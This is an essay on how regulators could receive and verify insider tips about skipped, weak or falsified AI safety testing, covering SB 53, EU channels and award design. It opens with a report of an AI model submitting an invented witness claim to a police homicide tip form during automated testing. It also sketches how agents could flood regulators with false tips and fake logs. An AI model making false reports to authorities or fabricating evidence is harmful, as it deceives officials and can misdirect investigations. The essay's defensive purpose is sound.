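In July 2026, an AI model sent a false tip to the police. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, where the model filled in the page's form and claimed to have seen "someone matching the description in the area". The model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*).

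The police site marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Officials did not explain why the filter caught it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28. The police first learned of it on October 7, when Anthropic told them, almost twelve weeks after the model sent it.

Asking for a checkable record on the form would probably have stopped this tip, which contained no name, time or detail that a detective could verify. But if the spam filter discarded a real witness's message for the same unexplained reason, the police would not notice that either. An office that receives AI testing tips should have a person read a random sample of those its software rejects.

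Someone who wanted to overwhelm a regulator could use AI agents to submit far more false tips. If agents added 10,000 false tips to the original 1,000, and the stricter screen still wrongly passed only 1% of false tips, investigators would receive about 110 false leads along with the 16 real ones. The share of real leads would fall from 62% to 13%, or to about 1% under the looser screen. Agents could also write in convincing technical language and attach invented logs, so the screens would probably pass a larger share of false tips.

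Confirming tipsters' identities is the strongest defense against fake tips, because an agent that can generate 10,000 logs cannot easily get a lawyer to vouch for 10,000 employees. The Senate's chip bill would require tipsters to submit information under penalty of perjury to qualify for an award, so a person would be responsible for what an agent wrote. It would also let the Commerce Department stop accepting reports from anyone who had sent several it found not credible. A ban does little against someone who can invent new names, so the office would still need identity checks.

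Honest insiders can also use AI to explain a technical problem clearly or to disguise a writing style that colleagues would recognize. It would therefore be better to judge tips by whether their contents can be checked than to reject every tip that seems machine-written.

### Who would read the tips

SB 53 lets employees who handle critical safety risks use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate authority. For a false safety report, that should be the Attorney General's own office, since only it can sue for SB 53's penalties. The Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, but a falsified test that has not yet hurt anyone usually doesn't count as one. A tip sent to the wrong office could be delayed by weeks.

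The institute also criticizes SB 53 for not guaranteeing anonymity or confidentiality to people who report outside the company. The older law that created the hotline requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential, but only during the initial review. An insider choosing between the hotline and a lawyer would want to know whether their identity stays confidential after that.

Officials also have to understand the tip. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. One expert could compare a logged score with a published one. But judging whether a hacking test was too weak might require rerunning it with better tools and fifty attempts, which takes computing power and access to the right checkpoint. The state could hire an outside evaluator, but the few organizations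 with the skills often depend on the same developers for access. Legislators also removed protection for outside evaluators from SB 53 shortly before passing it.

The same article cites an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier laboratory was "Not Very Confident" or "Not Confident At All" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The article does not give the sample size. If 10 randomly chosen people answered, the result would be consistent with up to about 26% of all staff being more confident, and if 100 answered, with up to about 3%. Respondents to a whistleblower group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the survey predates most of the current arrangements. The survey is weak evidence of how many people distrust the government, but it supports the idea that some potential informants do.

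The European AI Office has a tip channel specifically for AI. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might prefer it if they cannot find an expert authority at home. The Commission can demand information from American companies that sell their models in Europe, so it could act on such a tip. But an employee in San Francisco would give up some protection, because California's laws cover reports to American authorities more clearly than those to foreign ones. The AI Office does not appear to have said publicly how many tips it has received. California's first yearly summary is due from January 2027.

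In their guide, Ganz and Koch recommend that authorities publish the number of cases, their outcomes and how long they took. Outcomes would tell insiders the most. For example, learning that two of nine tips had led to corrected safety reports would help them judge whether coming forward was worth the risk, which the number of tips alone would not. With so few developers, the Attorney General's office might need to combine several years' figures to avoid identifying anyone.

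Insiders who hear nothing may assume that nobody is acting. The EU directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The Senate's chip bill allows 60 days to decide whether a tip is credible and requires updates at least every 90 days. Both timelines are too slow for a tip about a model that launches next week. An AI testing office should decide within a few days whether an upcoming release makes a tip urgent.

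If officials don't act on a tip, the insider has no other way to enforce SB 53. California's Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue over Labor Code violations and share the penalties, but SB 53's testing rules are in a different code. Extending that right to AI testing would let insiders enforce the rules themselves. But a lawyer who took 40% of a $300,000 award would earn $120,000, too little to pay for years of litigation and expert witnesses. A right to sue would need higher penalties or a rule that the losing company pays the legal fees.

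### Matching the design to the failure

A regulator that confirmed insiders' identities and asked for checkable records could probably recognize most good tips about skipped and falsified tests. Experts could still disagree about whether a test is weak, so a confidential reporting system like aviation's suits tips about weak tests better than an award does. The table pairs each failure with the design most likely to reveal it.

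| Kind of deficient testing | Design most likely to surface it | Why it fits | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped | Paid tip to the Attorney General | Several people know, and a broken promise is easy to check | The company may call the model a minor update |
| Shortened | Protected reports from outside evaluators, plus confidential reports from staff | Evaluators can count their days of access; staff need not see a breach | There may be nothing to punish unless the company misdescribed the test |
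| Different version | Confidential reports without penalties, plus a form that lists both checkpoint identifiers | Nobody has to accuse a colleague | Someone still has to compare the identifiers |
| Weak attempt | Confidential reports without penalties, followed by an expert rerun | Engineers can describe a poor method as a shared hazard | The whole team may believe in the method |
| Selective reporting | Paid tip through a lawyer, with a hash of the full results | The missing result can be checked without publishing trade secrets | The omission may be a lawful redaction |
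| Falsified | Large fixed award for the first witness, with a hash of the original log | Few people know, and they may have a lot to lose | The only witness may be the culprit or an AI agent |
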